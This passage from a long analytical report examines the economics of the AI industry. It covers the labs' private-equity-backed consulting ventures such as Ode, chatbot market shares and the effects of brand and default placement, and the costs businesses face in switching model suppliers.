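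Anthropic's venture is smaller, and Anthropic has a smaller part in it. The venture has $1.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). Anthropic and two private equity firms, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, each supplied $300 million, and Goldman Sachs supplied $150 million. That leaves $450 million for other backers, such as Apollo and Sequoia Capital. In May the venture bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm founded in 2024, and built its staff around that firm. In July Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced that the venture would be called Ode with Anthropic and that two of Fractional's founders would run it. If ownership is proportional to investment, Anthropic owns a fifth of Ode, and most of any profit from Ode's fees will go to the other investors.

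Fractional ended an 11-month partnership with OpenAI when it joined Anthropic's side, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) describes Ode's approach as "Claude-first", meaning it uses Anthropic's models where they suit the job and rivals' models where they don't. This partly follows Gerstner's rule at IBM, though Ode's engineers may be slow to recommend a rival's model that is only slightly better.

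### Why the labs went to private equity

A private equity firm raises money from investors, buys companies, tries to make them more profitable and sells them, usually after several years. An agreement with one firm gives a lab access to hundreds of companies, and the firm can use its board seats to push their managers to adopt the lab's product. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* calls these portfolios a built-in distribution channel, especially for mid-sized companies that have no AI specialists. Anthropic also hopes to turn projects that work at one company into templates for others.

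The owners have a strong reason to cooperate. If a private equity firm expects to sell a company for 12 times its yearly profit, an AI project that saves $2 million a year adds $24 million to the sale price, so even a $3 million fee looks cheap. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, also cites a finding that 85% of buyers consider a company's AI-enabled finance systems when they value it.

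But access of this kind is hard to keep exclusive. TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield back OpenAI's venture, while Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Apollo back Anthropic's. Goldman Sachs invested in both. The private equity firms will also sell their portfolio companies in a few years, perhaps to someone who prefers another supplier. And introducing a lab to a company is easier than making a new system work there. The Next Web describes the record of large software projects at private equity companies as mixed.

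### Competing with the firms that sell the models

The labs relied on consultancies and systems integrators (firms that make a client's software work together) to reach large companies before they had their own ventures, and they still do. Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to make Claude available to more than 470,000 staff, and KPMG agreed to do the same for 276,000 in May 2026. PwC promised that month to train 30,000 people to use it. These firms pay for Claude themselves, and their staff can recommend it to clients. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, reports that Anthropic put $100 million into a network of more than 100 such partners. OpenAI put $150 million into a similar network that includes Accenture, Bain and Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

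A lab that sells services competes with the consultancies that help sell its models. Ode had about 160 engineers in August, and Deloitte has roughly 3,000 times as many people. If the big consultancies felt threatened and steered even a few clients towards Google, Anthropic could easily lose more than Ode brings in.

Anthropic divides the market between its consulting partners, which lead the work for the world's largest companies, and Ode, which serves mid-sized ones such as community banks and regional health systems. The division is already blurred, since KPMG is Anthropic's preferred partner for private equity, where Ode also started. In October, Anthropic was planning another consultancy with the British private equity firm Hg, with offices in London and Berlin and a launch expected by the end of 2026. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026)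 notes that such ventures bring the labs into more direct competition with Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

So far, the consultancies have mostly responded by cooperating with everyone. McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini invested in OpenAI's venture. Accenture belongs to both labs' networks and has also launched a forward-deployed engineering service aligned with Microsoft, according to MarketScale. This makes sense for Accenture, which can follow its clients to whichever model is best, but it helps the labs less, because a consultancy that sells every lab's models gives none of them an advantage.

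The consultancies are also skilled at helping clients reorganise, which the labs may not be. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubts that AI labs can talk to boards and chief executives about reorganising a business. OpenAI replied that it often discusses AI strategy with boards. BCG's head of partnerships made the narrower point that consultants are good at helping an organisation through change. Labs may be able to outbid Accenture for AI engineers, as Forgepoint Capital argues, but good engineers can't make a client's reluctant staff use the tools they build.

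### Results since the launches

Ode has shown the most so far. It grew from roughly 100 engineers at its launch in July to about 160 in late August. That month it bought a second consultancy, Casper Studios, which had only about a dozen consultants according to The State of AI, so most of the growth probably came from hiring. Parekh (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal article in the newsletter *AI*, and CRN's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* name four clients between them.

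| Ode's client | Owner or investor | The work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlain, a maker of garage-door openers | Blackstone | Three-person teams help to build a "digital doorman" that recognises faces and reports parcels | Forecast of yearly revenue from this line by 2030 raised from at most $160 million to $500 million |
| Sphera, a software company | Blackstone | A custom internal tool, plus automation of customer support and project planning | Bottlenecks from slow tasks cut by 70% |
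| Citrin Cooperman, an accounting firm | Blackstone | Mapping auditors' work for AI agents | None yet |
| Baker Tilly, an accounting firm | Hellman & Friedman | Mapping auditors' work for AI agents | None yet |

All four have an owner or major investor that also founded Ode. This confirms that private equity can deliver a first set of clients, but it doesn't show much about whether a company with no such connection would choose Ode over Accenture. Sphera's figure comes from Ode. Chamberlain's is a forecast for a new product, so it will be hard to separate the engineers' contribution from that of the cameras, the advertising and the shops.

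Demand, at least, seems strong. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said in October that Ode couldn't keep up with it, according to *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Blackstone's $300 million investment gives Gray a reason to sound enthusiastic, but other evidence also points to a shortage of engineers more than of clients. Ode's executives admit that the people they want, who have both founded companies and built systems, are rare.

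The Deployment Company was slower to start, and in late July it was still choosing its first clients from among companies that already worked with OpenAI. It also lost its sponsor inside the lab. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, took on the private equity venture in April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026), and announced in August that he was leaving. Chief revenue officer Denise Dresser left the same week after less than a year, and OpenAI's second-in-command, Fidji Simo, had stepped down in July for health reasons. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to strategy. Still, consulting depends on personal relationships, and clients and investors will have to get to know new people.

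Neither venture seems to have published its revenue, and they may not have settled how to charge. The labs and their private equity partners were still working this out after Ode's launch, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. Charging for results may appeal to clients, but it moves the risk to the supplier. If a project costs Ode $750,000 and the fee is a quarter of what the client saves in a year, Ode would lose $250,000 on a client that saves $2 million and make $500,000 on one that saves $5 million. The two sides also have to agree on how much the client saved. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's technology chief, acknowledged in an interview with The Decoder that there is no universal formula for the return on an AI project.

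Some clients may be getting very little for their money. Accordion's *AI in PE* (2026) puts private equity's spending on AI deployment ventures in 2026 at $15.5 billion and claims that most of it can't be linked to higher earnings. Accordion sells advice to the finance chiefs of private equity companies, so it has an incentive to reach that conclusion. But the claim is plausible, because most projects probably wouldn't raise profits within a few months of starting.

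### Are services a business or a sales expense?

Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, has said it is easy to imagine Ode as a trillion-dollar company if it executes well. The case for this begins with the size of the market. Lichtenberg writes that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. At a 15% margin, those six dollars yield 90 cents of profit, more than the software dollar could yield at any realistic margin.

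The difficulty is that Ode's profits would be small next to Anthropic's revenue and spending. If Ode's 160 engineers each brought in $1 million a year at a 30% margin, it would make $48 million. Anthropic's one-fifth share would be less than $10 million, or about what Anthropic takes in from customers in an hour and a quarter. If Ode instead matched Accenture's revenue and margin, it would earn about $9.6 billion a year. Anthropic would get $1.9 billion of that, a fraction of what Patel's figures imply that a large lab spends on experiments. For Ode to be worth a trillion dollars at 25 times its yearly profit, it would have to earn about four times as much as Accenture does.

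Accenture needs about 774,000 people to earn that money, and an AI lab might do the same work with far fewer. In *The Intelligence Layer*, fullmetalresearcher bases an openly speculative argument on this. Clients pay for a finished document, at a price that reflects the hours professionals used to spend writing it. If a small team with a model can produce the document for much less, the client, the services firm and the lab can share the difference. The lab can take a minority stake in the services firm instead of owning it, and keep the income from tokens, which is close to what Anthropic has done with Ode.

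The argument's weakness is that Ode's competitors can buy Claude too. If three people can now do work that used to take thirty, so can three people from Deloitte, and the firms can undercut each other until most of the savings go to clients. Lichtenberg already expects Ode to charge a fraction of what the biggest consultancies do. fullmetalresearcher replies that client work produces corrections and examples that improve the lab's model in that field. But this feedback worries some customers. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, has been warning companies that the labs are absorbing their data and will end up competing with them. Karp sells an alternative, but his warning follows from the case for the ventures, because what a lab learns from one bank is worth most when the lab can sell it to another.

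The less ambitious view is that the ventures exist to sell tokens, and that fees only have to cover part of the cost. For example, three engineers who each cost $500,000 a year would cost $750,000 for six months with a client. In this example, the client pays nothing for their time, and the lab keeps half of its token revenue after paying for inference.

| Client's extra spending on tokens | Left for the lab each month | Time to recover $750,000 |
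|---|---|---|
| $20,000 a month | $10,000 | 6 years and 3 months |
| $100,000 a month | $50,000 | 15 months |
| $500,000 a month | $250,000 | 3 months |

Providing free engineers to a large customer would be well worth the cost to a lab. For a community bank with a small token bill, it would be a waste of money unless the bank paid most of the cost. The lab's return also depends on how long the client stays and whether token prices keep falling. Only the additional spending the engineers generate counts, since some clients would have bought the tokens anyway.

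### What Palantir's record suggests

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and large companies, made this way of staffing projects famous, and Northslope's founders came from there. Palantir's engineers worked on site with customers and built software around their operations. In 2019, 16 years after its founding, the company lost about $580 million on revenue of $743 million, and critics called it a consultancy that pretended to sell software. Its first profitable year was 2023. By 2025 it had revenue of about $4.5 billion and an operating margin of around 32%, twice Accenture's.

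Palantir got there by reducing the labour each sale required. Its revenue per employee rose from about $310,000 in 2019 to $730,000 in 2024, while Accenture's was about $84,000. Its engineers kept meeting the same problems at different customers, and Palantir turned their solutions into reusable products. According to its 2020 share prospectus, it also ran early trials at its own expense in the hope of larger contracts later. Palantir's record supports the view that services are a cost of selling something else, but it also suggests that the cost can take many years to pay off. It is also only one company, and one that succeeded. Companies that tried the same approach and remained ordinary consultancies are too little known to be used as examples.

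Palantir owns the software that its engineers install, and another copy costs it little. The labs' recurring revenue comes from tokens, which cost money to serve and which a rival lab can also supply. The templates that Anthropic hopes for would be closer to Palantir's products, but Ode may own them, and Anthropic would then share the profit with Blackstone and Ode's other owners.

Palantir also chose customers who could pay. In 2019 its average customer brought in $5.6 million in revenue, far more than most regional health systems or mid-sized manufacturers will spend on AI. The labs' customers most like Palantir's are the large companies that spend the most on tokens. When Anthropic announced its venture, consulting firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC were leading the work at the largest of these companies.

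## Do consumers stay with a chatbot because of its name, its quality or its default placement?

ChatGPT has the best-known name in AI, yet in the year to May 2026 it lost almost a third of its share of visits to chatbot websites. Gemini gained most of that share, with help from Android and Google's search engine. Claude grew even faster from a much smaller base, although Anthropic has no phone operating system or search engine of its own.

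### How big ChatGPT's lead is

The web figures come from Similarweb, which estimates traffic from a panel of millions of internet users and from websites that share their records. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported them in June. Sensor Tower instead estimates how many people use each assistant, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The marketing firm Graphite adds phone apps to Similarweb's website visits, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

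| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits (Similarweb) | Mid-2025 | 76.4% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Website visits (Similarweb) | May 2026 | 52.7% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Monthly users (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits plus app sessions (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

Web traffic data leave out most chatbot use because most of it happens in phone apps. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* estimated that apps account for 83% of sessions worldwide. Graphite sells marketing services for AI search, so it benefits if the market looks large. Graphite checked Similarweb's website estimates against real traffic at eight sites but had no similar check for its app estimates.

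ChatGPT's share of sessions has fallen on Graphite's measure too, from 89% at the end of 2025 to 81% in September 2026, although the later count includes DeepSeek and the earlier one doesn't. ChatGPT's sessions barely grew between July 2025 and June 2026, so it lost share mostly because its rivals were growing. Its sessions started growing again in July 2026.

Similarweb's figures also leave out Gemini's use inside Google Search and Google's office software, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. So the web figures probably understate both ChatGPT's lead over other chatbot apps and the number of people who use Google's AI.

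Two of the rows together give a rough idea of how often people come back. Graphite counted 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, and Sensor Tower counted 1.1 billion monthly users in May, which works out to about 55 sessions per user. The same calculation for Gemini, with 662 million users, gives fewer than 12. The firms use different methods and the months don't match, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

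### Many users, most of them light

Evans thinks ChatGPT's audience is less secure than its size suggests. Only about 5% of users were paying in early 2026, and four in five users averaged fewer than three messages a day in 2025. He described usage as "a mile wide but an inch deep". He doubts that a better model would help much, since people who can't think of a use for ChatGPT now may not think of one later.

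But light users can be loyal. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) cites data from the research firm Yipit in which 50% of ChatGPT's desktop users still used it after 12 months, against 25% of Gemini's. Among paying users the gap was much smaller, 68% against 57%. Moore and Moore work for the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, but the pattern fits the session counts.

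Most people also use only one chatbot. Apptopia (2026), which tracks app use, found that 86% of American users used one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, while 11% used two and 3% used more. But people who try a smaller chatbot usually keep ChatGPT as well. By May, 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, according to Apptopia. These people can move their work between the two whenever they like. The much larger group who use only ChatGPT may never find out whether a rival would suit them better.

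If consumers stay with a chatbot because of its name, we would expect them to seek out ChatGPT, not try the others, and lose much of their preference when they compare unlabeled answers. If they stay because of quality, market shares should move when a lab releases something better, and the people who leave should be those who have tried several chatbots. If default placement matters most, a chatbot should be strongest on the devices and websites that promote it. These explanations can work together, since a default may lead someone to try a chatbot that they then keep because it is good.

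### What happened when researchers paid people to use Bing

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop users and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Before the experiment, 96% used Google for most searches. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments.

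| Treatment | What the researchers did | Result among Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered a payment, usually $10, to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose again | 58% took the $10 offer, and 33% of those who switched then chose to keep Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and Bing still had a 46% share among them after two months |

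Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference to which one they used, because nearly all of them believed Google was better. After two weeks with Bing, a third of the people who had switched chose to keep it, and 66% of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. In the group that the researchers left alone, 38% of the people still on Bing said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

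Quality had less effect than one might expect. For some participants the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results, which made them worse. People noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. (A fall of up to 9 points would also fit the data.)

The researchers then used a model of user behaviour to estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if people paid full attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points, but would leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year because many strongly prefer Google. So Google's lead is mostly due to user preference, though defaults can still move a large part of the market.

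The participants were more educated than Americans in general, and the results may differ on phones. Microsoft supplied some of the data, three of the researchers used to work there, and a fourth has consulted for Google.

Like Google, ChatGPT has many users who have never given a rival a fair trial. The experiment suggests that rivals can win some of them over by getting them to try another chatbot for a couple of weeks. But a search default is unusually powerful, because the browser sends every search typed in the address bar to the default engine unless the user remembers to change it. People who don't think to switch chatbots keep opening the app they already know, which for most of them is ChatGPT. That would change if a rival's assistant were built into a phone button or the search box.

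### Paying extra for the same aspirin

Economists can isolate the value of a brand name by comparing products that are otherwise identical. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) studied shoppers' choices between famous headache remedies and store-brand versions with the same active ingredient. At the American chain CVS, 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29 and 100 store-brand tablets cost $1.99. The average shopper chose the famous brand 26% of the time, and pharmacists only 9%. Chefs likewise bought fewer branded staples such as salt and sugar. The researchers concluded that shoppers' mistakes explain a sizeable part of the premium for branded health products, but much less of it for most food and drink.

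*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an article on the OECD's AI website that analyzes Similarweb data, found that Claude's visitors tend to go to programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, while ChatGPT's go to YouTube and Instagram. ChatGPT is also much more widely used. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults surveyed in February said they had used ChatGPT and 6% said they had used Claude. Programmers know more about AI than most people, so perhaps they rely less on a chatbot's name, as pharmacists do with drugs. But Claude has also been particularly good at coding, so they may simply be choosing the best tool for their job.

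Bayer's name also lets it charge three times as much, but OpenAI has not charged more for its name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched their standard consumer plans at about $20 a month, although far more people had heard of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's fame has brought OpenAI a much larger audience, but 95% of that audience doesn't pay, and there is little evidence that consumers would pay more for the name.

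### Comparing answers without the labels

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at Berkeley, comes close to a blind taste test. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before learning which is which. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will win:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

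A model that leads by 20 points should win 53% of the time, and one that leads by 100 should win 64%. In 2024 and 2025 the best models from the leading labs were usually within a few tens of points of one another, so voters who couldn't see the names were close to evenly split.

Most people stayed with ChatGPT as the top of the chatbot rankings changed, which is good evidence that something other than the quality of its answers keeps them there. A small difference in quality could produce a big difference in market share if everyone noticed it and picked the best chatbot, but then people would have switched each time a new one took the lead.

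The test has weaknesses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that large companies could try many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Voters also judge single answers, so the ratings leave out things like voice, speed, usage limits and how pleasant the app is.

People can also grow attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that they missed the way GPT-4o talked to them that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. This attachment gives OpenAI an advantage over rivals, but OpenAI can lose it by updating its product.

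### Three companies with channels of their own

Google, Meta and Microsoft have each promoted a chatbot through products that people already used, with very different results.

Google has had the most success with distribution. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*, Gemini's growth probably owes much to Google's promotion of it on Android phones, including notifications that lead people into Gemini chats. In 2025 nearly 90% of Gemini's mobile users were on Android, against 60% of ChatGPT's, according to a16z. Android runs on a little over 70% of the world's phones, so Gemini was doing much better where Google controlled the software. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* (2026) puts the overlap between the two companies' users at 95%, so Google can also reach almost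 all of ChatGPT's audience.

But placement wasn't the only reason people tried Gemini. Moore and Moore report that Gemini gained 10 million new users in the first week after Google released Nano Banana, an image generator that people shared widely. Google had been promoting Gemini on Android since long before then.

Meta has had more trouble keeping users. In August 2026 its chatbot app, Meta AI, overtook Gemini as the second most used in the US, with 17.7% of daily users, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Its churn rate, the share of users who stop using it, was 53%. Its users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app, while ChatGPT's spent 22. These figures cover only apps, so they exclude people who use Gemini in other ways.

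Microsoft's Copilot is the most informative case because it ran largely on OpenAI's models and Microsoft could promote it to everyone with Windows or Office. Copilot therefore had a model like ChatGPT's and far better placement, but its share of web traffic stayed at about 2%. The number of Americans using its consumer app each day fell from 1.1 million in March 2026 to 181,000 in July, and Microsoft then merged the app with its business version. In the Pew survey, 17% of American adults said they had used Copilot, almost three times as many as had used Claude. Windows and Office got people to try it, but few made it a habit. ChatGPT's name probably contributed to that, as did the Copilot app itself, which many people found less useful.

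### How Claude grew without a default

Rijo reports that visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January 2026 to 824 million in April. Apptopia puts Claude's share of Americans who use a chatbot app each day at 1.3% in December and 16.6% in July. Default placement can't explain this growth, because nothing on a phone or a search page sent people to Claude.

Nearly three quarters of visits to Claude's website were direct, and only 0.46% came through paid online advertising. The advertising figure doesn't capture the effect of Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials in February, which promised that Claude would never carry ads. OpenAI's unpopular Pentagon deal came the same month. Publicity therefore helped, but many of the newcomers also liked Claude. The share of new users still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45%.

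Claude's growth has since slowed. Visits to its website have been flat since May, and its daily app users in the US fell by 7% in August, twice as fast as the rest of the category. The slowdown came in the same quarter that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', as one would expect if consumers stay with a chatbot because of its quality.

Anthropic's brand went from little known to popular in a few months. This is worrying for OpenAI because a well-known brand protects its owner best when rivals need many years to build their own.

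### Is ChatGPT the next Netscape?

Netscape's browser had most of the market in 1996. Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and used its contracts to stop computer makers from removing it. By the early 2000s Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market. Developers found few lasting ways to make one browser better than another, and Evans thinks chatbots face the same problem because both products are basically a box to type in and a box for the results. He expects chatbot makers to copy each other's features too.

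Changing chatbots is much easier than changing browsers was in the 1990s, when downloading a browser over a phone line could take most of an hour. A chatbot app installs in seconds. Internet Explorer also eventually lost its lead despite being the default on Windows computers. Google released Chrome in 2008, and within about four years it was the most used browser worldwide. Chrome was faster, and Google advertised it on its own search page. Defaults seem to beat products that are about as good, but lose to clearly better ones that have another way to reach people.

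The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists exclusive distribution, default settings and bundling with existing products among the main risks to competition in AI applications. In September 2025 the American judge who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist barred it from signing exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or the Gemini app. Google may still pay phone makers to include Gemini, but not on the condition that they leave out ChatGPT.

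### What Apple pays, and what Google pays Apple

Siri, the assistant that comes with every iPhone, is one of the most valuable placements in consumer technology. In December 2024 Apple added ChatGPT to Siri to handle harder questions. Bloomberg reported that neither company paid the other, because Apple considered the exposure worth as much to OpenAI as money. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's own models, including those behind a new Siri, on Google's Gemini. The companies didn't disclose the price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

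In web search, Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to court records. Google can afford this because people who search see its ads. With Siri, Apple pays Google for a component, but keeps its own name on the assistant and decides what users see, so Google gets revenue without gaining much of a relationship with iPhone owners.

Apple's deal is evidence against the idea that a lab's brand will win on phones. Apple chose between suppliers and put its own brand on the result, so it can switch suppliers later without most iPhone owners noticing. The deal left OpenAI without the main role on the iPhone, although more than a billion people used ChatGPT.

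### Do memory and personal agents make it harder to leave?

A chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and preferences gives better answers, and the user loses that advantage by moving to a rival. Evans accepts that memory makes people less likely to switch, but he doesn't consider it a network effect, because one person's memories don't improve the chatbot for anyone else. He also notes that most people use chatbots too little to benefit from memory.

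Memory is also easy to copy, since much of it is text. In March 2026 Anthropic released a tool for people switching to Claude. The user pastes a prompt into the old chatbot that tells it to list everything it remembers, then pastes the reply into Claude. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require the rival's cooperation.

Personal agents might be harder to leave, because they act for the user rather than only answering questions. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that its competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada after six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts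 Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is a fast start, but it equals only about one in twenty of Facebook's daily users there when Meta last published that number. Meta AI's high churn is a reason to wait and see how many Muse users stay.

Connecting an email or shopping account to a new agent takes little effort. Moving what the old agent has learned about its owner's preferences would be harder. OpenAI's larger plan is for people to use their ChatGPT account to connect many other services, which could create a network effect if developers had to build for ChatGPT to reach customers. Evans is sceptical because developers could support both ChatGPT and Gemini with little extra work. Shops also don't want to lose contact with their customers. Evans points out that the grocery-delivery company Instacart makes all its profits from showing ads, which an agent placing the order won't look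 at. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on its site.

A trusted name probably matters more for agents than for chatbots. An agent's owner will quickly notice a wrong flight booking, but may never learn that the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel because the hotel paid a commission. By Shapiro's reasoning about reputation, trust can support a higher price where such choices are hard to detect. Anthropic, Google and Apple could all make a credible claim to that trust, and OpenAI now also sells advertising.

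### What advertising changes

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and 17% of daily users were seeing them by May, according to Tech Newsday. Evans says ads help pay for the 90% or more of users who don't subscribe, and may also let OpenAI give those users its more expensive models in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more.

OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small. By August it had reached $1 billion a year, or about $1 for each person using ChatGPT weekly. If 5% of a billion users each paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $12 billion a year. Advertising could become much larger. Meta earned about $160 billion from ads in 2024, or roughly $48 for each person who used its apps daily. ChatGPT's ad revenue per user would have to get much closer to Meta's to change OpenAI's position, and people spend far less time in ChatGPT than in Meta's apps.

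Advertising makes a large audience more valuable, which helps a company whose name attracts people who won't pay. Rivals can't offer a lower price than free, but they can show fewer ads, as Anthropic promised in its commercials. The search experiment suggests that this may not win over many people. The researchers removed most of the ads from Bing's pages for some users and found no clear effect on how many of them stayed. If chatbot users are equally tolerant, OpenAI can add many ads before it loses them. Google could still make this difficult by keeping ads out of Gemini for years and funding it with search profits.

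## Why do business customers stay with a model supplier or leave it?

Businesses have more reason than consumers to shop around for AI, because they pay far more for it and employ people to compare suppliers. But switching is also more work for them. A consumer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude loses some saved memories, while a company may have to rewrite and retest software and wait for its security department to approve the new supplier. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so its future depends heavily on whether their reasons to switch outweigh the difficulty of switching.

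### What a company loses by moving

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims. Its engineers have written pages of instructions and reworded them many times to prevent particular mistakes. A different model makes different mistakes, so they have to adjust the instructions again. They also need to test the new model on past claims whose correct outcomes they know. Some of those tests may rely on quirks of the old model, such as the order in which it lists its reasons.

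Agents are harder to move to another supplier than instructions are. The labs sell toolkits that let an agent search files, run code and remember earlier steps, and an agent that depends on one lab's toolkit must be changed to run on another's. Developers may have to change their agents even if they stay with the same lab. In August 2025 OpenAI gave users of its Assistants toolkit a year to move to a replacement before it shut the old one down.

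A company's data can also tie it to a supplier. The company can easily copy its original documents elsewhere, but the supplier may also hold months of conversations, a searchable index of the documents, and an agent's notes on how the company works. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) counts chat history among the switching costs that protect the big American labs, along with the credentials and access rules that let an agent into a company's other systems.

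Business customers may also stay because a new supplier needs approval. A bank's lawyers and security staff will want to know where the supplier stores data, how long it keeps the data and who pays if something goes wrong, and getting answers can take months. Taboga thinks approval matters most in finance, healthcare, law and government, where buyers need a supplier they can hold to a contract. Buyers don't get such a supplier by downloading a free model, but a cloud company that hosts the model might be one.

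Contracts and habits also discourage customers from leaving. A company that has promised to spend $5 million with a lab in return for a discount must pay even if it leaves. If it still owes $2 million and a rival offers to do the same work for $1.2 million, switching would mean paying the $1.2 million on top of the $2 million. The effect of habit is harder to estimate, but programmers who have spent a year learning what one coding tool does well will probably be slower with another for a while.

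Whether switching suppliers is worthwhile depends on the size of the bill. Suppose switching would cost the insurer $300,000 in staff time, and a rival would do the same work for 30% less. If the insurer's bill is $50,000 a month, it would save $15,000 a month and recover the cost in 20 months, by which time both suppliers will have replaced their models several times. If its bill is $1 million a month, it would recover the cost in one month. Large users have more systems to move, but their switching costs probably grow more slowly than their bills. This is a problem for the labs because they depend on large users. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software and can see what its customers buy.

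Price lists tend to exaggerate the savings from switching to a cheaper model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model's output price was half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi K3 used more tokens to reach an answer, so running Artificial Analysis' full set of tests cost only 29% less, by Taboga's figures. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast as Sol.

### What makes moving easier

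Many suppliers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a developer can often try a rival by changing a web address and the model name. Agents' connections to other software are becoming more standard too. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to databases and other tools, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following March. A company that has connected its customer database this way can use the connection with either lab's models, although it may have to set up permissions again.

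Routing software sits between a company's programs and the models, and can send easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to the best. A company that routes its work has already tested several models, so it can shift more work to any of them at little extra cost.

Some businesses use several model suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that paid either OpenAI or Anthropic paid both. These companies have already approved both suppliers and trained staff on both products. If they moved most of their spending from one to the other, many measures would still count them as customers of the first.

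Ramp argues that Google and Microsoft are the AI suppliers with real lock-in, because they can include AI in office software that companies already use. Ramp found that only 4.5% of businesses paid for Google's AI, but that figure excludes those that get Gemini through a Google Workspace subscription.

### How equally good models can give a company different results

A company may get better results by staying with its current supplier, even when a rival's model is equally capable. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a company builds an application on one supplier's model, then decides in a second period whether to switch to an equally capable rival. By then its engineers have learned where the first model goes wrong and how to correct it, which makes further work on the same family of models cheaper.

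Leaving out a term that is the same for both suppliers, the cost of building an application of quality Q in the second period is

cost if the company stays = cQ² / (1 + kα)

cost if it switches = cQ² / (1 + η)

Here c sets the general level of costs, α is how much people used the application in the first period, and k is how much the engineers learned from each unit of use. η is how much the first supplier published about its model, including tools and configurations that also help with a rival's model.

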